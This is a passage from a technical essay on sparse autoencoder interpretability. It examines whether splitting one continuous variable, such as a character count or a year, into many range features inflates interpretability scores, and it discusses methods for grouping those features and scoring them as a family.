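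These numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has produced them. They make it possible to separate the effect of better scores from the effect of counting one variable many times:

| How B's average counts the variable | Average |
|---|---|
| 50 times, at 0.95 | 0.800 |
| Once, at 0.95 | 0.751 |
| Once, at 0.60 | 0.749 |
| 50 times, at 0.60 | 0.713 |

Raising the variable's score from 0.60 to 0.95 adds only 0.002 when the variable is counted once. Almost all of the increase comes from counting it 50 times. The last row could apply to a character count that the judge can't read. Counting the variable once at 0.60 assumes that the 50 features together explain it no better than the old feature did. That assumption would need its own test.

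B is an extreme case because it gives a quarter of its features to one variable, whereas the character-count family in Claude 3.5 Haiku has ten features out of 10 million. If a family of ten features in a dictionary of 65,536 scored 0.20 above the rest, it would raise the average by 0.00003, and a random sample of 1,000 features would have an 86% chance of missing it. It would take about 650 such families to raise the average by 0.02. The increase in SAEBench therefore can't come from one well-tiled variable, and is unlikely to come mostly from tiling.

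The same arithmetic applies to any group of features that scores above average and grows with the dictionary. Zhang and Wang ranked features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature contributes. On DAME, their test of whether a description predicts the order of activations, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% accuracy and the rest averaged 64.1%. The difference was larger in BatchTopK SAEs, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter scored 69.9%.

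A wider dictionary could get a better average score by adding features that contribute little to the reconstruction, without improving any existing ones. For example, if doubling a BatchTopK dictionary added only features like those in its least dominant quarter, the average would rise from 65.9% to 67.9%. Zhang and Wang compared features within dictionaries, so they didn't test whether width has this effect. They also found no significant difference in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

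### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

Small differences between widths are meaningful only if the scores are stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests the stability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varies four pipeline choices (the corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the descriptions) and, separately, the SAE. For every method and both models, the four choices together account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE does.

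On Pythia-160M, the draw of passages alone accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the SAE accounts for less than 7%. The SAE's largest share is 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounts for 50%. The draw matters most for purity, where it accounts for 67% of the variance on one model and 62% on the other. Part of the corpus effect may be legitimate, since a feature for legal text should behave differently on computer code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

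None of these percentages isolates the effect of width. The paper mentions SAEs of varying sizes, but it compares BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard types. On Pythia-160M, the biggest gap between two types was 0.44 standard deviations, between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation. The same two differed by 0.01 on fuzzing. A width effect could be larger or smaller than these gaps, and it might appear on one method but not another.

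The noise matters most when the two scores come from different pipelines. Depending on the corpus, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and the average detection score varied by about 0.03. If one paper reports a score for a narrow dictionary and another reports a score for a wide one, a difference of that size could come entirely from the corpus. SAEBench uses the same corpus, explainer and judge for dictionaries of different widths, so much of this noise should cancel.

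Averaging many scores also reduces the effect of random errors in individual scores. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the middle half of detection scores for SAEs with 32,768 features lies between 0.62 and 0.80. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.13, which gives an average over 1,000 such features a standard error of about 0.004. A difference of 0.02 between two widths should therefore be visible even with somewhat noisier scores.

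An average over ten features has a standard error of about 0.04, which would hide the same difference. Noise is therefore a bigger problem when studying one variable's features than when comparing whole dictionaries. Choosing the best-scoring features would make this worse. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw of passages had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another.

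### Good scores on badly divided concepts

Even a stable, high score doesn't show that a feature marks a sensible division of a concept. The most thoroughly measured failure is absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for a particular S-word. Both should fire on that word, but training favors fewer active features, and the specific feature can also carry the information about the first letter. The general feature may therefore learn not to fire on that word. In Karvonen and colleagues' example, a feature fires on 95% of words that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

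To measure absorption, they trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter and found the main features for that letter. For each word that the probe classified correctly, they measured how much of the letter's direction came from the main features and how much from other features that had taken over. If the main features contribute M and the others contribute A, the absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

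The score is 0 when no takeover occurs, and 0.75 if the main features contribute 1 and the others 3. Absorption got worse with width for every type of SAE, although only slightly for Matryoshka. However, moderate widths don't always cause much splitting. Song and colleagues' variant with about 16,000 features averaged 1.04 main features per letter for Pythia-160M and 1.27 for Gemma-2-2B.

Detection with random negatives would seldom catch absorption. A feature for mammals that failed to fire on pigs could still get a high score for the description "mammals", since few random passages mention pigs. Similarly, a feature for counts above 60 might stop firing between 80 and 90, where a narrower feature fires instead. The description "more than 60 characters into the line" would then be wrong for those counts, and neighbouring negatives would reveal the error only if they included some of them.

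Zhang and Wang describe another failure, which they call sharding, in which two features have nearly the same decoder direction, and so add the same thing to the reconstruction, but fire in different contexts. They imagine an SAE that splits a colour concept by an unrelated property, such as the grammatical role of the word. Each feature would then represent colour in a particular context, and someone tracing how the model uses colour would see only the feature for the context they were examining.

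Zhang and Wang's real example compares two features from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M. The first fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder directions 0.21. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions tended to make the target word "aim" more likely, and their effects on the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

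This is good evidence that two features with different triggers can have similar functions. It is less clear that the split is bad, because definite articles and possessives are grammatically distinct. Short descriptions of the two features could be accurate and informative, but neither would mention what the features have in common.

On average across the SAEs, 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions lay largely within the other's, a pattern that absorption could produce. The 21.5% can't be taken as the rate of sharding, because neighbouring range features with little overlap would also fire at largely separate positions. Even in a circular family of only ten features, neighbours would exceed Zhang and Wang's main threshold for redundancy, a cosine of 0.7. To tell sharding from tiling, one would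 have to check whether the two features fire at different values of a shared variable or in different contexts unrelated to its value.

Scoring each feature separately also misses the incoherent splits that Kim and colleagues describe. In their system, DECODE, reviewers first compare the activating passages of similar features in pairs and remove incoherent splits. They then judge whether the descriptions of the remaining features fit, using three explainer models and three interpretability metrics. A feature that fails the first check therefore can't pass because of a high score. Kim and colleagues tested the system with three experts on a dictionary of 16,384 features.

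These reviewers would find range features hard to label, because the boundary between two ranges is arbitrary but the ranges are easy to tell apart. They could reasonably label two such features either way unless they had a separate category for parts of a continuous variable.

Paulo and Belrose tested divisions another way, by retraining the SAE on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features with a dictionary of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% with one of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. On Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries had less overlap when everything else stayed the same.

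Features that appeared in more of the runs had higher detection scores on average, so the score carries some information about stability. But many features with no counterpart in another run also scored well. One for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, and one for common words in formal and legal language scored 0.91. A high score shows that a description fits a feature, but another training run may still divide the same activations differently.

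For a tiled variable, this matching test might be too lenient. If two runs place ten evenly spaced features around a circle with different starting points, every feature is within 18 degrees of one in the other run, which gives a cosine of at least 0.95. If the encoders also matched, the test would count all ten as shared, even though their ranges could begin and end at different values. Checking whether the ranges are stable requires comparing the values at which the features fire.

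A higher average interpretability score also doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more useful for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on three language models. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score, and steering by how well amplifying a feature brought its concept into the model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant. The rank correlation was 0.30, so for any two SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features with the strongest effect on the model's predictions. Because all the dictionaries had the same width, the study doesn't show how width affects steering.

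Most of the evidence that dictionaries can divide concepts badly concerns discrete concepts, such as first letters, determiners, mathematical terms and legal citations. Absorption depends on one concept implying another, as "pig" implies "mammal", and two neighbouring ranges of a character count don't have that relationship. These findings show that per-feature scores can miss problems in how a dictionary divides a concept, but they don't measure how often this happens with continuous variables.

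### A direct test with one continuous variable

No published test appears to follow the interpretability scores of one continuous variable's features across dictionary widths. The closest studies each cover part of this question. Gurnee and colleagues compared the ranges of character counts on which features fire in dictionaries of three sizes, and Bhalla and colleagues plotted how features cover years and days of the week, but neither comparison measures how well descriptions of the features score. SAEBench compares scores across widths, but it picks features at random instead of selecting those that represent a continuous variable.

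A direct test would compare SAEs trained on the same layer of the same language model, at widths such as 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144. TopK SAEs would allow an exact match in sparsity across widths. The test should include at least one other type of SAE, since the encoder may affect whether tiling happens. It should also vary sparsity at a fixed width, because sparsity alone can change how a variable splits.

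*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes experiments on models that represent properties by blocks of directions instead of single features. The artificial data had 128 manifolds, with four present at a time. Some manifolds were split among several blocks whether the model had 128, 256 or 512 blocks. Increasing the number of active blocks from four to eight caused more splitting, and at eight every manifold was split. If a test of SAEs allowed more active features in wider dictionaries, splitting caused by the extra active features could be mistaken for an effect of width.

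Each width would need several seeds, perhaps five. The Gemma Scope collection can't provide them, since Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. Training every width on the same number of tokens, as Karvonen and colleagues did, may leave the widest dictionaries less fully trained, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes SAEs from different seeds more similar. The researchers should therefore check that the ranges have stopped changing with further training before they compare scores.

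The test passages must have known values of the variable. Years and character counts would make a good pair, because only the year is visible to the judge. A discrete concept of similar frequency, such as the names of chemical elements, would serve as a control. If the scores of its features rose as much with width as those of the range features, the increase would not be specific to continuous variables.

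For each dictionary, the researchers would select features by how strongly their activation depends on the variable, without looking at descriptions or scores, and record the range of values each one covers. They would give the explainer passages from all levels of activation, each long enough to show the preceding line break. They would then run two detection tests with the judge, one with random negatives and one with neighbouring negatives. They should use the same corpus, explainer and judge for every width, and repeat the tests with several draws of passages.

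These tests should also use many more passages per feature than SAEBench, which uses 14. If the judge is right 80% of the time, an average score over ten features with 14 passages each has a standard error of about 0.034 from the choice of passages alone. With 200 activating passages and 200 negatives per feature, the standard error falls to about 0.006. The features in one dictionary aren't independent, since they divide the same variable among them, so the comparison should treat each trained dictionary as one data point.

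The combination of results would be more informative than any single score:

| Ranges in the wider dictionary | Score with random negatives | Score with neighbouring negatives | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The variable has not split further |
| Narrower | Higher | Same | The test has become easier, which suggests inflation |
| Narrower | Higher | Higher | Descriptions fit the ranges better, with or without a gain in understanding |
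| Narrower | Lower | Lower | The edges have become harder to describe or to judge |

The third outcome would be the hardest to interpret, because narrower ranges can raise both scores without revealing anything new about the model. The researchers could measure how precisely all of the variable's features together predict its value, and compare that with a linear probe on the same activations. If the wider dictionary predicted the value no more precisely than the narrower one, the scores would have risen without a gain in precision.

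They should also calculate each dictionary's average with and without the variable's features. This would show directly how much one variable contributes.

A first step that takes less compute would be to measure the ranges in the SAEBench dictionaries, which already cover three widths and several sparsities. If a variable's ranges stayed as constant as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, splitting could not be raising its scores, and there would be little reason to train new dictionaries to study that variable.

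## How to find the features that belong to one variable

A family score treats all the features that represent one variable as a unit, so someone first has to decide which features those are. Mistakes in that choice can change the score a lot. In the invented example of a variable from 0 to 100, with one feature for each of ten equal ranges, the whole family explains 99% of the variance. Without the two features at the ends, it explains only about 50%, because when the other eight are off, the value could be near 0 or near 100. Leaving out the two middle features instead lowers the score only to 98%.

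### Starting from a known variable

The most direct method is to write prompts that differ only in the variable's value and record which features activate. Bhalla and colleagues collected such data for nine variables in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 199 prompts for years, 150 for temperatures, 99 for ages, and 420 for days of the week at different times of day.

The next step is to average each feature's activation at each value of the variable. Plotting these averages gives a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience, and the feature's preferred value is where the curve peaks. Sorting range features by preferred value orders the family, and for days of the week this order is circular.

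Some features have no single preferred value. A feature for years ending in 7 peaks once every decade, and its peaks in the twentieth century average 1952, a year on which it doesn't fire. Such features need a separate label because they can't be meaningfully sorted among the decade features.

Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, which in the temperature prompts is the word "outside", so they would miss a feature that fires only on the number of degrees. Because the temperature prompts also vary a number, some of the selected features may respond to the number 40 whether it refers to degrees or to someone's age. Testing the same features on the age prompts would help separate features that respond to temperature from those that respond to numbers in general.

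Which responding features to keep is less obvious. Bhalla and colleagues used a greedy procedure. They chose the decoder direction that explained the most variance in the activations, subtracted its contribution, and repeated the process on what was left. This finds a small set of directions that covers the variable's subspace, but that set may be much smaller than the family. If ten range features were evenly spaced around a circle, the first two choices would account for about 95% of the variance, so the other eight would look almost redundant, even though each fires on its own range. A safer way to find the whole family is to select features by how much their activation changes with the variable, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count.

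This supervised method is the most dependable way to test whether splitting inflates scores because the researcher knows the variable's value for every activation, but it can't find a variable that nobody has thought of.

### Similar directions and shared activity

When the variable isn't known, researchers have to group features by how they relate to one another, for example by joining those with similar decoder directions. If ten features have directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81, features two steps apart have 0.31, and features on opposite sides have −1. Most pairs therefore have dissimilar directions, but a clustering method could still collect all ten features by linking each one to the next.

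The chain breaks if the ranges are broad. With only five features around the circle, even neighbours have a cosine of just 0.31. A chain can also extend into another family if one of its features points in nearly the same direction as an unrelated one. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that decoder directions carry "no privileged information" about which features tile a manifold together. This conclusion seems too strong for a smooth, finely tiled curve, where neighbouring directions have to be similar. It is more convincing for broad ranges and for captured variables, whose few features may be nearly perpendicular.

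Another option is co-activation, meaning how often two features fire on the same token. It links features whose ranges overlap but misses those whose ranges are far apart. A feature for 20 to 45 characters and one for 100 to 130 can never fire together, because a token has only one character count. Goodfire gives an example from the temperature manifold, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Both belong to the same variable, but their directions may be dissimilar and they may never fire on the same token.

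Raw co-activation also links features that don't belong to the same variable. Features that fire on almost every token co-occur with every other feature, and some concepts often appear together in text without being parts of one variable.

### Parents and children

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used co-activation to build "feature families" in 2024. Its SAEs decomposed embeddings, which here represent the whole abstract of a scientific paper as one vector, for about 425,000 papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The method keeps only features that already have high interpretability scores. It then counts the abstracts on which features i and j both fire, and divides by the number on which i fires:

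$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method drops links below 0.1 and builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through their strongest links without forming loops. It then points each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. A feature with no incoming link becomes a parent, and the features below it become its children. Removing the parents and repeating the process reveals smaller families.

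Typical families had five to seven features. In the smallest astrophysics dictionary, child features fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another. In the largest machine-learning dictionary, the ratio was about 1.2, so the hierarchy was much weaker there.

Features for different ranges of a variable are not related in the same way as parent and child features. A feature for galaxies could be the parent of one for spiral galaxies, because every text about spiral galaxies is also about galaxies. The ranges "20 to 45 characters" and "35 to 60 characters" overlap, but neither contains the other.

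The spanning tree might usefully link overlapping ranges in a chain in the right order. But the next step would make the most common range the parent of its neighbours, which has no meaning for a character count. Ranges that don't overlap would not be linked. The initial filter is also a problem for research on scoring, because it could remove a family's badly described members before anyone scored the family as a unit.

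### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues' solution is to treat the fact that two features avoid firing together as evidence that they belong together. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

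The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between features i and j when the state of every other feature is fixed. Switching feature j on then multiplies the odds that feature i fires by e^(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 therefore makes the odds about 7.4 times as high, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.4. If the coupling is zero, feature j adds no information about feature i once the others are known.

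Holding the other features fixed removes some false links. For example, two features might often fire together only because both are common in legal documents. If a third feature fires on legal text and accounts for this pattern, the coupling between the first two should be close to zero. If no feature represents legal text, the false link can remain.

The signs of the couplings depend on how the SAE represents the variable. Under capture, the same few features fire at every value, so their couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, each feature excludes the others, so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution produces a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarise the signs within a group G by their average over all pairs:

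$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

Values of ρ close to +1 in a small group indicate capture, and values close to −1 in a large group indicate shattering. A large group with a value in between is diluted. For example, if ten range features lie along a line, and the nine neighbouring pairs have positive couplings while the other 36 pairs have negative ones, ρ is −0.6. Whether this counts as shattering or dilution depends on the threshold, so an orderly family like the one for character counts can fall near the boundary.

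Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of active features, and even 512 features have 2⁵¹² patterns. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the couplings that best predict each feature from all the others, with a penalty that limits the number of nonzero couplings. They then apply Louvain clustering, which finds groups with strong internal links, to the absolute values of the couplings. Ignoring the sign allows features for distant ranges to join the same group. Finally, they check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation in the group's activations, as expected for a manifold.

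On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, and the features in each group could rebuild all eight types of shape. This also worked for SAEs that had not captured the shapes compactly.

Language models are harder, partly because many features rarely fire. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on one token in 10,000. By chance, they would fire together about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no shared activations in a million tokens is almost no evidence that they exclude each other. If each fired on 10% of tokens, they would fire together about 10,000 times in a million tokens, so finding no shared activations would be strong evidence that they do. The method should therefore find mutually exclusive features for ranges of a character count much more easily than those for decades. The number of pairs is also an obstacle, since a dictionary of 32,768 features has about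 537 million pairs.

### Five measures on three variables

Bhalla and colleagues tested how well five similarity measures could separate features for colours, days of the week and temperature in Llama. They used the supervised method to select the top three features for each variable, then compared every pair. A good measure should give high values to pairs within a variable and low values to pairs from different variables.

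| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Direct dependence, with the other features fixed | Among the two clearest separations |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature fires when the other does | Among the two clearest separations |
| Pointwise mutual information | Shared firing relative to chance | Not singled out as a success or failure |
| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activation | Failed to recover the groups |
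| Decoder cosine | Directions of the features | Failed to recover the groups |

The test is very small, since nine features give only nine pairs within the groups and 27 between them. The way the features were chosen could also have put decoder cosine at a disadvantage. If the top three came from the greedy procedure, each feature after the first was chosen to cover a direction that the earlier ones didn't, which tends to select features that point in different directions.

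Conditional co-activation can't link features that never fire together, so its success means the three features for each variable probably often did. The test therefore doesn't show whether the Ising model is better in the hard case of features for distant ranges, where it has the clearest theoretical advantage.

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the Ising method without choosing variables in advance, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is an advantage over the supervised method, but we can't tell from a few successful groups how many families the method missed or merged.

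They found that the best way to see a group's geometry was to project the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions, which showed the geometry more faithfully than plotting the features' own activations. The projection is good evidence that the directions cover the right subspace, but weaker evidence that the features fire at the right values, because it uses the original activations.

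The researchers warn that recovering manifolds after training is "possible but unreliable". Features that respond to several things blur the statistics, and the groups can be only as good as the underlying tiling. Their theory also predicts that capture and shattering give clear clusters but dilution doesn't. They judge that the SAEs they trained on Llama show dilution, which is the least favourable case for the method. Goodfire, the company behind the study, also doubts that grouping directions after training is the most efficient approach.

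### Dictionaries that learn groups

The alternative is to build groups into the dictionary before training. Dalili and Mahdavi do this with subspace-aware SAEs, which group several directions into each block. For each input, the encoder computes a vector with a few entries for each block. The SAE keeps the s blocks whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The entries in an active block can be positive or negative, and there is no penalty for using several at once.

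A single block can replace a whole family of range features. If one block covers the character count, it is active at both 40 and 60 characters, but the activations lie at different points in its subspace. The block doesn't divide the count into ranges, so there is no reason for a larger dictionary to create finer ranges as long as one block still covers the whole variable.

Dalili and Mahdavi train their SAE with the loss

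$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

Here Eₖ and Dₖ are the encoder and decoder of block k. The second term is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the block uses each of its dimensions, so the penalty encourages the block to use only the dimensions it needs.

They also prove a counterpart to their result that the usual loss favours splitting. If the block has at least as many dimensions as the property and the penalty is small enough, the loss is lowest when one block represents the whole property. The proof allows only one active block and otherwise makes much the same assumptions as the splitting result, so it doesn't cover a character count that traces a curve either.

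On GPT-2, with the same data and training budget, the subspace-aware SAE had an average absorption of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for a TopK SAE and 0.192 for a BatchTopK SAE. Their interpretability scores were almost the same, at 0.833, 0.831 and 0.840 respectively. A dictionary can therefore have considerably less absorption, which is one kind of bad feature splitting, with hardly any change in its average interpretability score.

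The most relevant example is a block of six directions in GPT-2 that fires on days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi contrast it with earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found 9 features for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. The block has six directions instead of 35, but it combines several variables that a reader still has to separate. It may also miss some of the variation in these temporal concepts, since Dalili and Mahdavi found that capturing 90% of it takes 14 dimensions.

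Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea for vision models in *Structuring Sparsity*, under the name block-sparse featurizers. They test three versions. The simplest keeps the k strongest blocks, as a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features. The second also makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shrinks every block towards zero by a fixed amount, which removes the weak ones. None uses a ReLU, because allowing only positive numbers would confine each block to part of its subspace.

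In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested the featurizers on artificial sums of manifolds. Single blocks explained between 93% and 97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, close to the achievable 99%. A TopK SAE's best set of the same number of directions explained about 53%. The data were built to match the featurizers' assumptions, so the gap may be smaller in real models.

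Their test on the image model InceptionV1 comes closest to replacing range features for a real continuous variable. Earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE features that each respond to curves within a narrow range of angles. In this test, a single block was active at every angle and reconstructed the whole family of curves as one connected shape. The block contained a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the original neurons respond to two opposite orientations. Someone examining the range features separately could easily have missed this pattern.

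Blocks can also shorten the description of which parts of the dictionary are active. With 8,192 blocks of four directions, specifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits, while specifying any 64 active features among the same 32,768 directions takes about 664. Fel and colleagues compared total description lengths on the vision model DINOv3, counting the bits for specifying the active parts, the activations, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest total description, and all three versions did better than single directions.

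The researcher still has to choose the block size, the number of blocks and how many can be active at once. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of 16 directions in DINOv3, the average block effectively used only about three, so a somewhat large size may do little harm there. But the best size for images could be too small for text. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku occupies about six dimensions, so it would have to be split across blocks of three or four. A block that is too large can capture a second variable in its spare dimensions, much as the temporal block in GPT-2 combined several.

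Even a suitable size doesn't guarantee one block per variable, since manifolds can still split when more blocks are allowed to be active, as in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Fel, Kowal and Byun also expect that block sparsity won't suit every domain. The features of an existing SAE can't simply be turned into blocks, so anyone checking whether its scores are inflated still has to group the features after training.

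A researcher who has found the right block also has to work out what the positions inside it mean. The directions in a block can be rotated together without changing the reconstruction, so no single direction has a fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues use the block's overall strength to measure whether a concept is present, then use principal component analysis to find the main ways its activations vary. Dalili and Mahdavi say they don't yet know how values are organised within their blocks and often rely on manual inspection. To establish that a block represents the character count, a researcher would still need to use text with known counts and check whether the counts appear in order along a curve.

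## How to score a feature family, and whether that should replace per-feature scores

A family score could measure how well a variable's features predict its value, how few of them are needed to reconstruct its manifold, how well a single description fits them, or whether changing them changes the model's behaviour in the right order. A family can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, it may predict the value exactly but use far more features than it needs.

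### Predicting the value

The most direct score comes from reading the variable off the family's activations. A researcher collects passages with known values, uses some of them to fit a predictor that turns the activations into an estimate v̂ of the value v, and tests it on the rest. The score is the share of the variance that the estimates explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v-\hat{v})^2}{\sum (v-\bar{v})^2}$$

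One weakness is that a flexible predictor can make a messy family look good, because it may recover the value from features that no reader could combine. Range features allow a simpler version that a reader could work out by hand. If vᵢ is the value at which feature i fires most strongly, the estimate is the average of these values, weighted by activation:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i}{\sum_i f_i(x)}$$

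For instance, if a feature that peaks at 32 characters has an activation of 1 and one that peaks at 48 has an activation of 3, the estimate is 44. Last-digit features have no single peak, so this version would fail on a family of features that represents years, even if a fitted predictor did well.

The result also needs to be compared with a ceiling, since no family can give a value more precisely than the model represents it. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe on the full activations reached an R² of 0.985, so a family at 0.98 would have lost very little. The formula also covers only passages where the variable is present, so features for years could get a perfect score even if they also fired on recipes that mention no year.

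Dalili and Mahdavi ran a similar test on concepts with discrete members instead of graded values. For each of ten concept families, they used logistic regression on a few features to predict which member was present. Accuracy on held-out examples was 68.9% with six features of a BatchTopK SAE and 86.2% with one six-direction block of their subspace-aware SAE.

They considered only features and blocks that fired on at least half of a family's examples. A feature for one member, or for one range out of ten, would rarely qualify. The ordinary SAE may therefore have contained more information about the members than this test could detect. Accuracy also doesn't account for distance, so mistaking Monday for Tuesday counts as much as mistaking it for Thursday.

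### Rebuilding the manifold from a few features

Bhalla and colleagues measure compactness with a score they call restricted R². For a chosen number n, they pick the n decoder directions that best fit the manifold, set every other feature's activation to zero, and decode what is left. If m is the variable's own contribution to an activation vector and m̂⁽ⁿ⁾ is the version rebuilt from n features, the score is

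$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat{m}^{(n)}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar{m} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over the test points. Only artificial data gives m exactly. In a language model, researchers have to approximate m with prompts that differ in little except the variable's value.

The formula uses the features' real activations, so features with the right directions can still score low. Suppose ten features divide a circle into equal arcs, and each fires only on its own arc. The directions of any two neighbours span the plane, but together the two features fire on only a fifth of the circle, so their restricted R² is 0.19. All ten together reach 0.97. Two perpendicular features active around the whole circle could reach 1.

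A tiled variable therefore gets a low score at small n even if its ranges are clear and easy to describe. The score measures how many features it takes to represent the variable, which matters to someone who wants a compact dictionary, but not whether a reader could put those features in order.

### One description for the whole family

A judge could read a single description of the family, such as "calendar years", and use it to make two predictions for each passage: whether the family is active and, if so, which value it carries. Balanced accuracy (BA) would measure the first. For the second, a rank correlation ρ could compare the judge's values with the values decoded from the activations. One way to combine them is

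$$S = (2\,\text{BA} - 1)\,\rho$$

The score is 1 if both predictions are perfect and 0 if either is no better than chance. (A negative result would count as 0.)

"Any year" wrongly describes a feature for the 1940s, although it could score about 0.995 in a detection test with random negatives. It correctly describes the whole family, and a judge could use it to read off the value. "Text with line breaks" might predict when a family is active, but it gives the judge no reason to count characters, so ρ should be close to zero.

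Even with a better description, the judge may be unable to count characters, in which case a short program could supply the values. The character count also has a value at every token, so there are no natural negatives, and only the value part of the score remains.

No published test seems to score both parts, but *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* scores the first. GPT-4o wrote a "superfeature" description from the descriptions of a family's members, then predicted which scientific abstracts would activate the family. The score was F1, which is high only if GPT-4o finds most of the activating abstracts and is usually right when it predicts activation. The median F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six dictionaries.

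The correlation between predictions and activations gives a rough comparison of families with single features. For astrophysics abstracts, the median correlation was 0.70 to 0.76 for families and 0.85 to 0.98 for single features. For machine learning abstracts, it was 0.59 to 0.71 for families and 0.65 to 0.71 for single features. A description broad enough for a whole family may predict activations less well than a description of a single feature, although the two tests used different judge models and sampled abstracts differently.

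Feature families did not consistently score better in wider dictionaries. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, their median correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.70 in astrophysics and rose from 0.60 to 0.71 in machine learning. The number of active features also rose, from 16 to 64, so these changes can't be attributed to width alone. The families consist of broad topics and their subtopics, so the test doesn't show whether one description could cover a graded quantity.

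### Changing the value and watching the order

The scores so far could all be high for a family that the model never uses. An intervention tests this by moving the family's activity to a different value and checking how the model's behaviour changes. To move a passage x to the value v′, a researcher could add

$$\sum_{i \in G} \big(\bar{f}_i(v') - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

to its activation vector. Here G is the family, f̄ᵢ(v′) is feature i's average activation at v′, and dᵢ is its direction. After repeating this for K values in order, the researcher compares every pair of results. If C pairs are in the right order and D are in the wrong order, the score is Kendall's tau:

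$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Seven temperatures form 21 pairs. If the model's answers swap two neighbouring temperatures and order the rest correctly, τ is 0.90.

Bhalla and colleagues did a similar experiment in Llama without SAE features. They divided each variable into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved a prompt's activations from one average to the next in small steps. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" after "which is", and these changed smoothly along the path. This is evidence that the model uses the curve, but it doesn't show that an SAE's features could move the model along it.

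*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* changed the results of a literature search by raising or lowering every feature in a family by the same amount. This was about as accurate as changing single features. Lowering a family worked better than rewriting the query in words, but raising one did not.

Raising a whole family makes even less sense when its members are range features, because doing so would signal every value at once. A test of order has to weaken one feature as it strengthens the next.

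Order is also a crude measure when the behaviour has only two outcomes. A line either has room for the next word or it doesn't, so all counts below the limit produce the same behaviour. τ would be the same even if the family didn't distinguish a count of 10 from a count of 20. A high τ is most informative when the model can give many different answers, as it can for temperature.

### Two existing tests of feature groups

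*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests whether the features in a group share a theme. The experiment used a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained on a small model that writes simple stories. The researchers grouped the features into 73 clusters by measuring how much each feature contributes to neurons that another feature dominates.

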